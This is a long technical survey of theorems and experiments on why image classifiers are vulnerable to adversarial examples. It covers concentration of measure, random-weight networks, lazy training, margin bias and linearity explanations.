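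The proof works for any set E, not just a set of errors. In an appendix, Mahloujifar and colleagues apply it to the classifier's predictions, so neither the premises nor the conclusion involves true labels. They sort the predicted categories into two groups, so that the smaller group still has a fair share of the inputs, and expand each group to take in nearby inputs. Nearly every input then lies close to both groups, and therefore close to some input with a different prediction. This requires that the classifier not make the same prediction for nearly all inputs. On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, if no prediction covers more than 99% of the inputs, at least 99% of them are within 0.113 of an input with a different prediction.

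Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) had already proved a result that needs no true labels in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. They assume that each image comes from a generator, a function that turns a list of random Gaussian numbers into an image and never stretches distances by more than a factor L. A classifier of images is then also a classifier of lists. Among sets of lists with the same Gaussian probability, half-spaces, the sets on one side of a flat boundary, grow the least in probability when all points within a given distance are added. It follows that if the classifier gives each of two answers half the time, at least 95% of lists are within a distance of 2 from a list with the other answer, so at least 95% of images are within 2L of an image with the other answer. A typical list of 100 numbers lies about 10 from the origin, so 2 is a fairly small move. The altered image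 also comes from the generator, so it is as natural as the original. How much this implies about photographs depends on L and on how well the generator imitates them.

Dohmatob's own theorem applies to one category at a time. It assumes a transport inequality, which limits the average distance the category's inputs must move to turn their distribution into another. The limit depends on how much the two distributions differ and on a noise level σ. A Gaussian distribution satisfies this inequality with σ equal to its largest standard deviation in any direction. If a classifier gets a proportion e of the category's inputs wrong, its accuracy on the category must fall steeply once an attacker can move inputs further than σ√(2 ln(1/e)). For an error rate of 1%, this distance is about 3σ, and at twice that distance accuracy is at most 1%.

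A corollary extends this to the maximum norm, with a critical size smaller by a factor of √n. That can't be true for every classifier. Suppose that a category has a standard Gaussian distribution over 784 numbers, and that a classifier recognises it only when the first number is negative, so it gets half of the category wrong. According to the corollary, an attacker who may change every number by up to 1 could raise the error to practically 100%. The error actually rises to 84.13%, because changing the other 783 numbers has no effect, as with the single blue value in the cube. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) proved that 84.13% is the lowest possible value in this setting.

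The theorems have these premises:

| Theorem | Input distribution | Required of the classifier | Where true labels enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on two concentric spheres | Makes some errors | Through the error rate |
| Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi | Output of a generator with limited stretch | Gives more than one answer, none of them nearly always | Nowhere |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Categories of limited density on a sphere or cube | The predicted category fills at most half of the space | Through the density of each category |
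| Mahloujifar and colleagues, main theorem | Any with concentration of measure | Has an error rate above a threshold | Through the error rate |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, appendix | Any with concentration of measure | Gives no answer nearly always | Nowhere |
| Dohmatob | Each category satisfies a transport inequality | Makes some errors on the category | Through each category's distribution and error rate |

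The requirements in the third column are weak, and almost every classifier in use meets them. Whether the theorems explain why image classifiers are vulnerable therefore depends almost entirely on the second column.

### Whether photographs are spread out enough

In high dimensions, even a small departure from an even spread over the cube can break the density condition. Suppose that the images of a category are spread evenly over a slightly smaller cube, with sides of 0.993 instead of 1. Because there are 3,072 dimensions, the smaller cube has only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the full volume. That is less than the possible safe part at a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so the theorem guarantees nothing. This doesn't make the category robust, since if the other categories fill the same smaller cube, we can rescale everything and apply the theorem again.

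Shafahi and colleagues studied the effect of dimension by enlarging the 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits in MNIST, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at distance r with some probability if and only if every classifier of digits twice as wide and high is vulnerable at 2r with the same probability. Euclidean distances between images also double, so the enlargement doesn't change the problem. A higher dimension tightens the bound, but identical neighbouring pixels increase the density of the image distribution at the same rate. Networks with ordinary training became easier to fool on the larger digits, which must be a failure of training because the limit hadn't changed relative to the distances between images. For networks trained to resist attack, the tolerated distance doubled with each doubling of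 the width, as the theorem predicts.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 images, which have about as many values (3,136 and 3,072 respectively). Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10. They suggest that this is at least partly because photographs vary more than digits and so are more spread out. Dohmatob attacked an MNIST network that was 98% accurate and found that its accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply, as the theorem predicts. But these experiments measured particular networks, and we can't tell from a network's failure rate whether it failed because no classifier could succeed or because training found a poor one.

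In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how concentrated actual images are. Among all regions that contain at least 5% of the images, they looked for the one that contains the fewest images after it is expanded by r. If even this expanded region contains most of the images, no classifier with an error rate of at least 5% can be robust, because its errors form one of the regions considered. The share of images outside the expanded region is the intrinsic robustness, the highest robustness that any classifier with at least that error rate could have.

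They could not search all regions, so they searched a limited family. For the maximum norm, their algorithm found the densest clusters of images, drew a box around each, and took everything outside the boxes as the region. On CIFAR-10, with 40 boxes, this region contained 5.9% of the test images before expansion and 18.1% after expansion by 8/255. A classifier that was wrong exactly in this region would have an adversarial risk of 18.1%, so the intrinsic robustness is at least about 82%. They repeated the search for regions containing at least 12.7% of the images before expansion, which is the error rate without attack of the robust network that Mądry and colleagues trained. The expanded region then contained 29.2% of the images, whereas the network fails on more than half of them under attack.

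Two years later, Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces, such as all images darker than a certain average brightness. The flat boundary makes it easy to count how many images the expansion adds. They first tried both methods on Gaussian data, where the right answer is known. For a region with 5% of the data and r = 1, the lowest possible share after expansion is about 26%. The half-space method gave 26.4% and the box method gave 89.8%, so the earlier estimates had evidently been far too high.

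On CIFAR-10, regions with 5% to 6% of the test images grew as follows:

| Perturbation size (maximum norm) | Mahloujifar and colleagues, boxes | Prescott and colleagues, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| 4/255 | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

At 8/255, the intrinsic robustness is therefore at least about 93.7%, and the maximum for a classifier with a 5% error rate is 95%. Handwritten digits gave a similar result. In 2019, the network by Mądry and colleagues seemed close to the limit, with an adversarial risk of 10.7% against an estimated minimum of 8.3%. But the half-space method found a region that grew only from 1.25% to 1.75% at the same perturbation size, so there was still plenty of room for improvement.

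Apart from sampling error, better searches can only raise these estimates of intrinsic robustness. Each estimate is based on a region that grows slowly, and a better search would replace it only with one that grows more slowly. Future estimates therefore can't restore concentration of measure as the explanation for adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

In the maximum norm, however, the inequality would guarantee little even if images were spread evenly over the cube. It would only ensure that a region with 5.2% of them grows to at least 6.1% at a distance of 8/255. Euclidean distance is a better test of the premise. If images were evenly spread, a region with 5.1% of them would have to grow to at least 79% at a distance of 0.98. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region of that size in CIFAR-10 that grew to only 6.6%.

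The half-space also provides a counterexample that needs no labels. Suppose a classifier gives one answer inside the half-space, which contains 5.2% of the images, and another outside. Only 1.1% of the images are outside the half-space but within 8/255 of it, so even if all the images inside are vulnerable too, the prediction-change risk is 6.3%. If these images had concentration of measure at this distance, almost all of them would be vulnerable by the appendix theorem.

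This classifier is useless for telling cats from trucks, though, and the estimates don't measure how close the boundaries between ten real categories must come to the images. Intrinsic robustness uses the error-region definition, under which a perfect classifier has no risk. Prescott and colleagues get an adversarial risk of 6.3% by taking the true labelling and making it wrong inside the half-space. They point out that a learner may be unable to find such a classifier. So the estimates rule out one explanation for the weakness of trained networks, but they don't show that training can produce a robust one.

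### Robustness requires data in a small volume

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) instead ask what a robust classifier implies about the data. They scale the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1, with every input at least r from the edge. Suppose the classifier gives the correct answer on at least 90% of the inputs in some category, even after any Euclidean change of up to r. Let R be the region where it predicts this category, and let S be the part of R where no such change alters the prediction. If we expand S by r, the result still lies inside R.

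The Brunn–Minkowski inequality limits how little a set can grow. It states that the nth root of the expanded set's volume is at least the nth root of the volume of S plus r times the nth root of the volume of the unit ball. Since R contains the expanded set and the unit ball contains R, it follows that

volume of S ≤ (1 − r)ⁿ · volume of R ≤ exp(−nr) · volume of R.

For n = 3,072 and r = 0.1, the safe part fills at most 10⁻¹³³ of the region, but it must contain 90% of the category's inputs. Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", meaning that they lie in a tiny part of the space. The term is confusing because the earlier theorems rely on concentration of measure, which is almost the opposite and requires data so spread out that everything is close to everything else.

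Crowding is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient, because all the categories might crowd into the same small set, which would make even ordinary accuracy impossible. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each category has its own small set and few of its inputs come within 2r of another category's set.

They also give an example on the sphere in which few inputs are vulnerable. The first category occupies a small cap that extends 0.1 from a central point P, and its inputs are distributed so that every distance from P up to 0.1 is equally likely. The second category is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A classifier that draws its boundary around the cap is never wrong. With r = 0.01, the only vulnerable inputs in the first category are those between 0.09 and 0.1 from P, which make up 10% of that category. In high dimensions, practically none of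 the second category lies near the cap. The isoperimetric inequality still holds, and most of the cap's surface is close to its edge, but few of the first category's inputs are there. The density at P is infinite, so the bound by Shafahi and colleagues for the sphere gives no guarantee. Shamir and colleagues objected that natural images may be like this.

### Human vision

When people sort pictures, they give more than one answer, give no single answer nearly all the time, and make mistakes, so they meet every condition in the third column of the table of theorems. If the theorems applied to photographs at small distances, nearly every photograph would have some tiny change that makes a person see a different object. Pal and colleagues consider this implausible and begin their paper with the objection that humans are robust, though not perfect, classifiers of natural images.

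The label-free theorem also applies to the true labelling. On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, if no correct category covers more than 99% of the inputs, then 99% of inputs are within 0.113 of an input whose correct category is different. If we believe that, for most photographs, no small change alters the correct category, we have to reject the premise that photographs are spread out like points on that sphere.

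Pal and colleagues assert that human vision is robust without testing it. The theorems prove only that a harmful change exists, not that anyone can find it. Attackers find such changes in networks by computing gradients, but nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement, so changes that fool people could exist undiscovered. This argument is stronger for larger changes. It is weak for changes too small to see, because someone who can't tell two pictures apart has no basis for classifying them differently.

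The theorems also assume that a classifier assigns a category to every point, whereas people can decline to answer, as they would for the static that fills most of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues mention that a "don't know" category could escape their bounds, since the regions with real categories could then be very small, but that an attacker could still do damage by pushing images into "don't know". People don't fail to recognise a panda after an invisible change either, so their ability to abstain doesn't defend the premise about the input distribution.

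Some networks provide firmer evidence than human vision. Pal and colleagues cite certified defences for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which mathematically guarantee that no change within a stated distance alters the prediction on some images. Existing guarantees cover only fairly small distances. But if a theorem about every classifier implies that almost all images are vulnerable at some distance, one network with guarantees for a substantial share of them at that distance shows that one of the theorem's premises is false.

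## Results for typical networks: random weights and weights after training

The theorems that hold for every classifier don't explain why image networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, because photographs are not spread out enough. Results about typical networks avoid this problem by making the weights random instead of the inputs. We fix one input, such as a photograph, draw all the network's weights at random, and ask how likely the network is to change its prediction within a short distance of that input.

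Training by gradient descent starts from a network like this, so labels can't cause any vulnerability the network has before training. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that if each input is vulnerable in most networks, then most networks are vulnerable on most inputs, whatever distribution the inputs come from. Their result therefore covers problems for which a robust classifier exists. They consider these the interesting cases, because people classify images without suffering from adversarial examples.

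### A proof by rotation

The shortest proof is in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025). It uses an isoperimetric inequality, as the theorems about every classifier do, but applies it to rotations of a single input instead of to the distribution of inputs.

The simplest case is a fully connected network, in which every first-layer neuron receives all d input numbers. The network computes one score, and the sign of that score is its prediction. Each neuron computes a weighted sum with no constant added, then applies a fixed function called the activation. The activation, for example the arctangent, is odd, which means that reversing the sign of the sum reverses the sign of the result.

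The proof begins by exchanging the random network for a random input. Rotating the input has the same effect on the first layer as leaving the input alone and rotating the weights in the opposite direction. If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with the same variance and a mean of zero, the rotated weights have exactly the same distribution as the original ones. So we can draw a network, rotate the photograph at random, and get the same probabilities as if we had left the photograph alone. (The rotation turns the whole list of d numbers in d-dimensional space. It scrambles the picture into something like static and doesn't just tilt it.)

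The next step is to show that neither prediction is rare. Because all the activations are odd, the network gives x and −x opposite scores. If d is even, turning x into −x is a rotation. Every rotated copy with a positive score then has a partner with a negative score, so half of the rotated copies with nonzero scores are positive and half are negative.

The last step is isoperimetry. If a set takes up a share p of all rotations, then at most exp(−(d − 2)ε²p²/8) of the rotations are farther than ε from it. Two rotations that are ε apart send the input to points no farther apart than ε times the input's length, where length means the Euclidean distance from the point with all values zero. With p = ½, nearly all rotated copies are close to a copy with a positive score, and nearly all are close to one with a negative score. Setting ε to τ/√(d − 2) gives the theorem. For any input and any τ, the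 probability is at least

1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32)

that the prediction changes within τ/√(d − 2) times the input's length, unless the score is exactly zero to begin with.

For τ = 12, the probability is 97.8%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the distance is 21.7% of the image's length. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the distance falls to 3.1% of the length.

These distances are larger than necessary. In a fully connected network, the rotated copies of an input fill a sphere, so we can use Lévy's inequality, which is sharper and reduces 21.7% to about 5.1% at the same probability. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of 27.7, so a 5.1% change has a length of 1.4, less than the 1.74 that the standard budget allows in some directions.

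Daniely accepts the weaker inequality because it also holds for convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of the input. In these layers, d is the number of values at each position. A colour photograph has only 3 values per pixel, which is too few for the theorem to guarantee anything, but the result is informative for layers that receive many values at each position.

Only the first layer has to be random in this proof. The later layers can have any depth, width and weights, as long as their activations are odd and their weights don't depend on those of the first layer. Most image networks use a different activation, ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU isn't odd, so the pairing of x with −x fails. For ReLU networks of fixed depth, Daniely instead draws a few random rotations of the input and shows that the network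 almost certainly gives both signs among them, so each sign occurs for at least 1/log d of the rotated copies. Because this share is less than half, the guaranteed distance grows by a factor of about log d.

### One gradient step

The rotation proof shows that a small harmful change exists but not how to find it. An older series of proofs explains both why such a change exists and how to find it, by showing that networks with random weights behave almost like linear classifiers near any given input.

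Suppose a linear classifier has d independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/d and no constant term. Its weight vector has a length of about 1. In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given input, so the score is small, typically about the input's length divided by √d. For the mid-grey image this is about 0.5. Moving the image one unit against the weight vector lowers the score by about 1, so a move of about 0.5, less than 2% of the image's length, is typically enough to change the prediction. Moving it one unit in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 0.018. This is why Szegedy and colleagues could fool networks with changes much smaller than the noise the same networks tolerated.

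The same calculation applies to the standard budget of 8/255. Shifting each value by this amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by about 1.39. For 99.4% of random linear classifiers, the mid-grey image's score is smaller than this in magnitude, so the attack can change its predicted class.

A ReLU network without bias terms resembles this classifier. Its score equals the dot product of the input with the score's gradient at that input, and for random weights this gradient is also nearly perpendicular to the input. But the gradient changes as the input moves, so a step that would flip the prediction if the gradient stayed constant might not.

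Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that the gradient changes very little over the distance needed to change the sign of the score. They gave the inputs a length of √d, which makes both the score and the gradient roughly 1 in size. If the activation is smooth, the gradient changes by only about 1/√d for each unit the input moves, ignoring logarithmic factors, so one step of fixed length along the gradient is enough to change the sign. For ReLU, they could replace the gradient with the sum of the first layer's weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its output weight. This direction doesn't depend on the input, so the same change works on most inputs.

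Other proofs extended this to more kinds of network. Daniely and Schacham's proof required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. A random layer that narrows this much can still change its output in every direction after many of its inputs have switched off, so the gradient can't become small near the input. Bubeck and colleagues dropped this condition for networks with two layers. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) returned to networks of any fixed depth and allowed layers to widen and narrow. They divided the network at its bottlenecks, the layers narrower than all earlier ones, because a bottleneck limits the number of directions in which nearby inputs can differ in later layers.

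Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width, which had left open whether extremely wide networks might be more robust. Their proof requires the score to be nearly linear along the line that the attacker follows, but doesn't require the gradient to be stable all around the input. The score at an input depends on each first-layer weight vector only through its dot product with that input. The rest of the weight vector remains random, and the proof uses this randomness to calculate what happens at the altered input.

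| Result | Layers | Width | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number | Each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also well above d | ReLU or smooth | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | No layer exponentially wider than another | ReLU | One gradient step |
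| Montanari and Wu | Two or more | No upper limit | Almost any | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Any number if odd, a fixed number if ReLU | Any if odd; not extremely narrow if ReLU | Odd or ReLU | None given |

Most of these theorems describe what happens as networks become very large, and some require networks far too large to build. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ) neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the width of the widest layer and C is an unspecified constant. Even with one hidden layer and C = 1, both the input and the hidden layer would need more than 10^700 dimensions. For networks of practical size, the evidence is experimental. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, attacked 200 random residual networks at ten random images each,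 for a range of image sizes. For images with at least about 100 input values, the distance to the nearest adversarial example, relative to the length of the image vector, fell in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values, as the theorems predict.

### How close the boundary comes

De Palma and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the distance from a given input to the boundary, for random networks with infinitely wide hidden layers. With high probability, the smallest change that crosses the boundary is at least of the order of 1/√d relative to the size of the input, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds for the Euclidean norm, the maximum norm and the sum of absolute changes. They call this a robustness guarantee, although the other papers present the same rate as a weakness.

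With the actual constants, the guaranteed distance is tiny. For a fully connected network and the mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, we can be 95% sure that an attacker fails if the changes to all the colour values add up to less than 0.011. This is equivalent to changing a single colour value by less than three of its 255 steps. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their constants could be improved, so the bound is useful mainly for showing how the distance depends on dimension.

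A second part of their theorem concerns a direction chosen before the weights are drawn. If an input to a fully connected network of this kind moves 30% of its length in that direction, it has at least a 50% chance of crossing no boundary, however large d is. In high dimensions, a random network can therefore tolerate large random changes to its input while remaining vulnerable to tiny deliberate ones.

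### Which networks count as typical

All these results depend on how we draw the weights. As in the toy class, a different distribution can reverse the conclusion.

Depth is one example. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, which rules out adversarial examples. Daniely's paper includes a formula that helps explain this. Suppose that two inputs have equal lengths and a correlation u, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. After a very wide random ReLU layer, the correlation is

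(u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)) / π.

This is always larger than u, so each layer makes the two inputs more alike. For perpendicular inputs, the correlation is 0.32 after one layer, 0.87 after ten and 0.996 after 100. A network with one hidden layer gives such a pair different predictions about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% for a network with 100 hidden layers. Like a constant classifier, the typical deep network of this kind is robust because it gives nearly all inputs the same prediction, which also makes it useless for classification.

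Constants in the classifier also affect whether a small change can flip the sign of its score. If we add 10 to the score of the random linear classifier, the mid-grey image gets a score of about 10 instead of about 0.5, and the standard budget is far too small to flip the sign. Montanari and Wu give a similar example in which each neuron outputs zero until its weighted sum exceeds 1. If the inputs are short, no neuron reaches that threshold and a small change has no effect. Their theorem therefore fixes the length of the inputs relative to the weights.

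The usual weight distributions are realistic for networks before training, since engineers start from Gaussian weights of about this size. But training changes the weights, and a trained network has many properties that a random network is unlikely to have, such as the ability to distinguish images of cats from images of trucks.

De Palma and colleagues describe one case in which the results would carry over completely to trained networks. Suppose that a random network produces the correct labels, and that a learner chooses at random among networks from the same distribution, giving more weight to those that fit the training labels. Knowing the labels narrows the learner's choice, but averaged over all the labels that might have occurred, the learned network has the same distribution as an untrained one. Real photographs aren't labeled by a random network, so this is at best an approximation.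 In their own experiments, ordinary training didn't change the order of magnitude of the distance to the boundary, but on CIFAR-10 it shortened the distance to roughly a third.

### Training that barely moves the weights

A very wide network may fit its training data with only a slight change to each neuron, which theorists call lazy training. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden neurons, in which each neuron's weight vector ends up within C₀/√m of its starting point, for a constant C₀.

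They proved that for any given input, with high probability over the starting weights, every network in this region changes its prediction after one gradient step on the input, with a length on the order of 1/√d times the input's. The network sums the outputs of m neurons and divides by √m, so moving every weight vector by C₀/√m changes the network's output by at most C₀. The gradient also stays close to its original value, because only about √m of the m neurons switch on or off.

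The theorem covers all networks in the region at once, so neither the training algorithm nor the labels matter. Even training against attacks can't help if the weights stay in the region. Wang and colleagues conclude that the error under attack, measured as corrupted-instance risk, is at least 90% for any distribution of inputs of equal length. This risk is never smaller than the prediction-change risk, so the bound holds for every labelling.

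The researchers tested this by training networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They stopped training a network when any of its weight vectors was about to leave the region, and every network still had a test error below 1%. When they shrank the images to vary d, the smallest change that fooled a network was roughly proportional to 1/√d. The theorem requires at least d^2.4 neurons, or 8.8 million for a full-size digit, but the pattern appeared in networks with 1,000 to 100,000 neurons.

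In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to resist attack and pulled the weights back into the region after every step. With 1,000 neurons, accuracy under attack fell sharply once the attacker could move an image by about 5/√d of its length, which is 18% for full-size digits. The researchers then let the attacker move images by up to 20% of their length and allowed the weights to move farther. Once weight vectors could move more than about 25/√m, training produced networks that resisted every attack in the test.

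For 1,000 neurons, 25/√m is 0.79, and the starting weight vectors have a length of about 28. Moving each vector by less than 3% of its length was therefore enough to find robust networks, at least on this easy task. The theorem applies to a small neighbourhood of the starting weights, and robust networks in the same class exist just outside it.

### Directions that training never changes

Suppose the top left pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every training image. Gradient descent adjusts a first-layer weight by multiplying an error signal by the weight's input. For this pixel the product is always zero, so its weights keep their random starting values however long training lasts. They don't affect the network's score on the training images, but an attacker can change the score by brightening the pixel.

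An attacker can do little by changing one pixel, but the same thing happens whenever the data leave some directions unused. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) assume that all inputs lie in a flat subspace, like points on a plane in three-dimensional space, and call the number of unused perpendicular directions ℓ. They use gradient descent to train only the first layer of a ReLU network with m hidden neurons. Every update to a neuron's weight vector is a sum of multiples of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace, and the part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace never changes.

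That part also remains independent of everything the network has learned. On inputs in the subspace, the perpendicular weights have no effect on which neurons are active or on the score, so they have no effect on training either. After training, a calculation for random weights still applies to them. If k neurons are active at an input, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data has a size of at least

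√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16).

Labels play almost no part in this proof. They determine the size and sign of each training input's contribution to the update, but not the subspace in which the update lies, so the perpendicular weights would stay unchanged even if the labels were wrong or shuffled. The theorem about adversarial examples also starts from the network's own prediction and shows that a nearby input gets the opposite one. Labels can still affect the distance to that input, because training determines how many neurons are active and the score that the attacker has to overcome. Melamed and colleagues argue that the score gives the network little protection, because the loss becomes almost flat as the score grows. Training therefore nearly stops raising the lowest scores while they are still small compared with the length of a high-dimensional input.

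To see how large the effect is on real images, Melamed and colleagues measured the variance of CIFAR-10 images and found that 216 directions account for 95% of it. If we treat the other 2,856 as unused and half the neurons as active, the perpendicular gradient is at least 0.48. A change of about 2 would then flip a score of 1, if the score were linear over that distance.

The theorem that guarantees a flip is much weaker than this estimate. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which for these values allows no more than eight hidden neurons. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push the score in the direction the attacker wants, the guaranteed distance is about 47 times the score. For a score of 1, that distance is greater than the norm of the mid-grey image. Real images also vary slightly in the 2,856 remaining directions, so training would change the weights in those directions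 at least a little.

A learner can avoid this weakness without changing the hypothesis class. If we set all the perpendicular weights to zero, the network's predictions on inputs in the subspace stay the same, and perpendicular changes no longer affect them. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller starting weights make the trained network more robust to such changes. L₂ regularisation also helps, because it shrinks all weights a little at each step and training on the data doesn't restore the perpendicular ones. Their experiments suggest that both remedies may also work in deeper networks. In this setting, the vulnerability therefore comes from the starting weights and the learning rule, although we can prove that it exists without knowing the correct labels.

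### Training towards the largest margin

Gradient methods can also end at a vulnerable network when the final weights depend only on the training data, so random starting weights can't be the whole explanation. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved this in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* for two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

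If gradient flow classifies all the training points correctly and continues forever, it favours networks with a large margin. The margin is the lowest score on any training point relative to the size of the weights, after reversing the sign of the score for points labelled minus. A large margin in this sense doesn't mean that the inputs are far from the boundary.

For example, a network with two neurons can fit 48 training points in 3,072 dimensions that are all perpendicular to one another and all of length 55.4, whichever 24 are labelled plus and the rest minus. One neuron's weight vector is the sum of the plus points and the other's is the sum of the minus points, each divided by 3,072. The score is the first neuron's output minus the second's, so every plus point scores 1 and every minus point scores −1. But if an attacker moves a plus point away from all the plus points and towards all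 the minus points at once, its score falls by 1/8 per unit moved and reaches zero after 8 units, or 14% of the point's length.

A robust network also exists, with 48 neurons, one for each training point. Each neuron subtracts a threshold from its weighted sum so that it responds only to inputs fairly close to its own point. Moving any training point by less than 27.7 does not change this network's prediction. But the network needs much larger weights, including the thresholds, to produce the same scores. Its margin is therefore smaller, which favors the fragile network under gradient flow.

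Vardi and colleagues proved that when the training points are nearly perpendicular and few enough, every network that gradient flow can converge to has this weakness at the training points. In their proof, as in the example, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training points. The attacker moves along the sum of the relevant training points, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its label. The labels therefore determine the direction of the attack, but in the example its length is 8 however the points are divided into 24 pluses and 24 minuses.

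The assumptions are far from ordinary image classification. Montanari and Wu give the permitted number of training points as about √d, which would be 55 for images the size of CIFAR-10's, but that dataset has 50,000 training images. Raw photographs are also not close to perpendicular, because their pixel values are never negative. Vardi and colleagues consider only the training points, so their theorem does not establish whether new inputs are vulnerable. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied new inputs for data in clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. They showed that gradient flow leads to networks that classify these inputs accurately but are vulnerable to small changes, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist.

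## Limits set by the form and size of the class

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity for trained networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples years before anyone proved that random networks are nearly linear around each input. Their argument begins with linear classifiers and applies to any weights, trained or not.

### Many small changes to a linear score

Suppose an attacker may change each of n input numbers by up to r. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers every number with a positive weight by r and raises every number with a negative weight by r. The score falls by

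r · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

which equals rmn if the weights have an average size of m. The limit r does not depend on n, but the fall in the score grows in proportion to n. In an image with thousands of pixels, changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

This flips the prediction only if the fall is larger than the original score, so we also need to know how scores grow with n. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel and the score grows only like √n. This holds for linear classifiers with random weights, so the standard budget nearly always flipped their prediction for a mid-grey image.

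However, training chooses weights that fit the images, so the contributions can add up instead of cancelling. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as images get larger, the score grows in proportion to n, as the shift does, and the ratio between them stays constant. They tested this by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200, with an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they had to move the small images a Euclidean distance of 4.6 and the large ones 31. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

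Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one category and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave all 5,000 pixels on the right about the same weight. If that weight is 1 and the threshold is halfway between the categories, every image has a score of −2,500 or 2,500. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can shift the score by only 157. To flip the prediction, the attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, and then a person couldn't name the category either.

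High dimension and a linear form are not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that a linear classifier of 3s and 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%, was wrong on 99% of digits when each pixel could change by 0.25. But a change of 0.25 is eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and Tanay and Griffin point out that the changes are easy to see. They resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas the changes that fool networks on photographs look like faint noise.

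The linear form does impose a different limit. A linear score changes at the same rate everywhere, so, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, it can't stay constant around each training point and still differ between them. A network with a hidden layer can do both, but they thought that trained networks stay close to linear because engineers prefer components, such as ReLU, that make training easy. Their main evidence was that changing the input by a single step, calculated as if the network were linear, usually causes a misclassification. On CIFAR-10 images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, a step of 0.1 gave one network an error rate of 87%.

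*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. The original images and their single-step adversarial versions lay in different regions, and a line in the direction of the attack crossed more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result rules out exact linearity, but a count of regions doesn't measure how much the slope changes from one to the next. In a wide random network, many neurons can switch on or off along the path of the attack while the gradient hardly changes.

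### Boundaries tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples by arguing that training can tilt a boundary towards the data without affecting accuracy. Suppose that all inputs lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with one category at −1 and the other at 1. The vertical line through zero separates the categories at a distance of 1 from each. The line x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 classifies every input the same way but passes within 0.1 of both categories.

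The tilt doesn't change any predictions here because the inputs don't vary vertically, and it would change very few if they varied slightly. Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect for Gaussian data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another. Turning the classifier's weight vector towards the low-variance direction, from an angle of 9° to 81°, changes only 0.2% of the predictions but reduces the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth of its original value.

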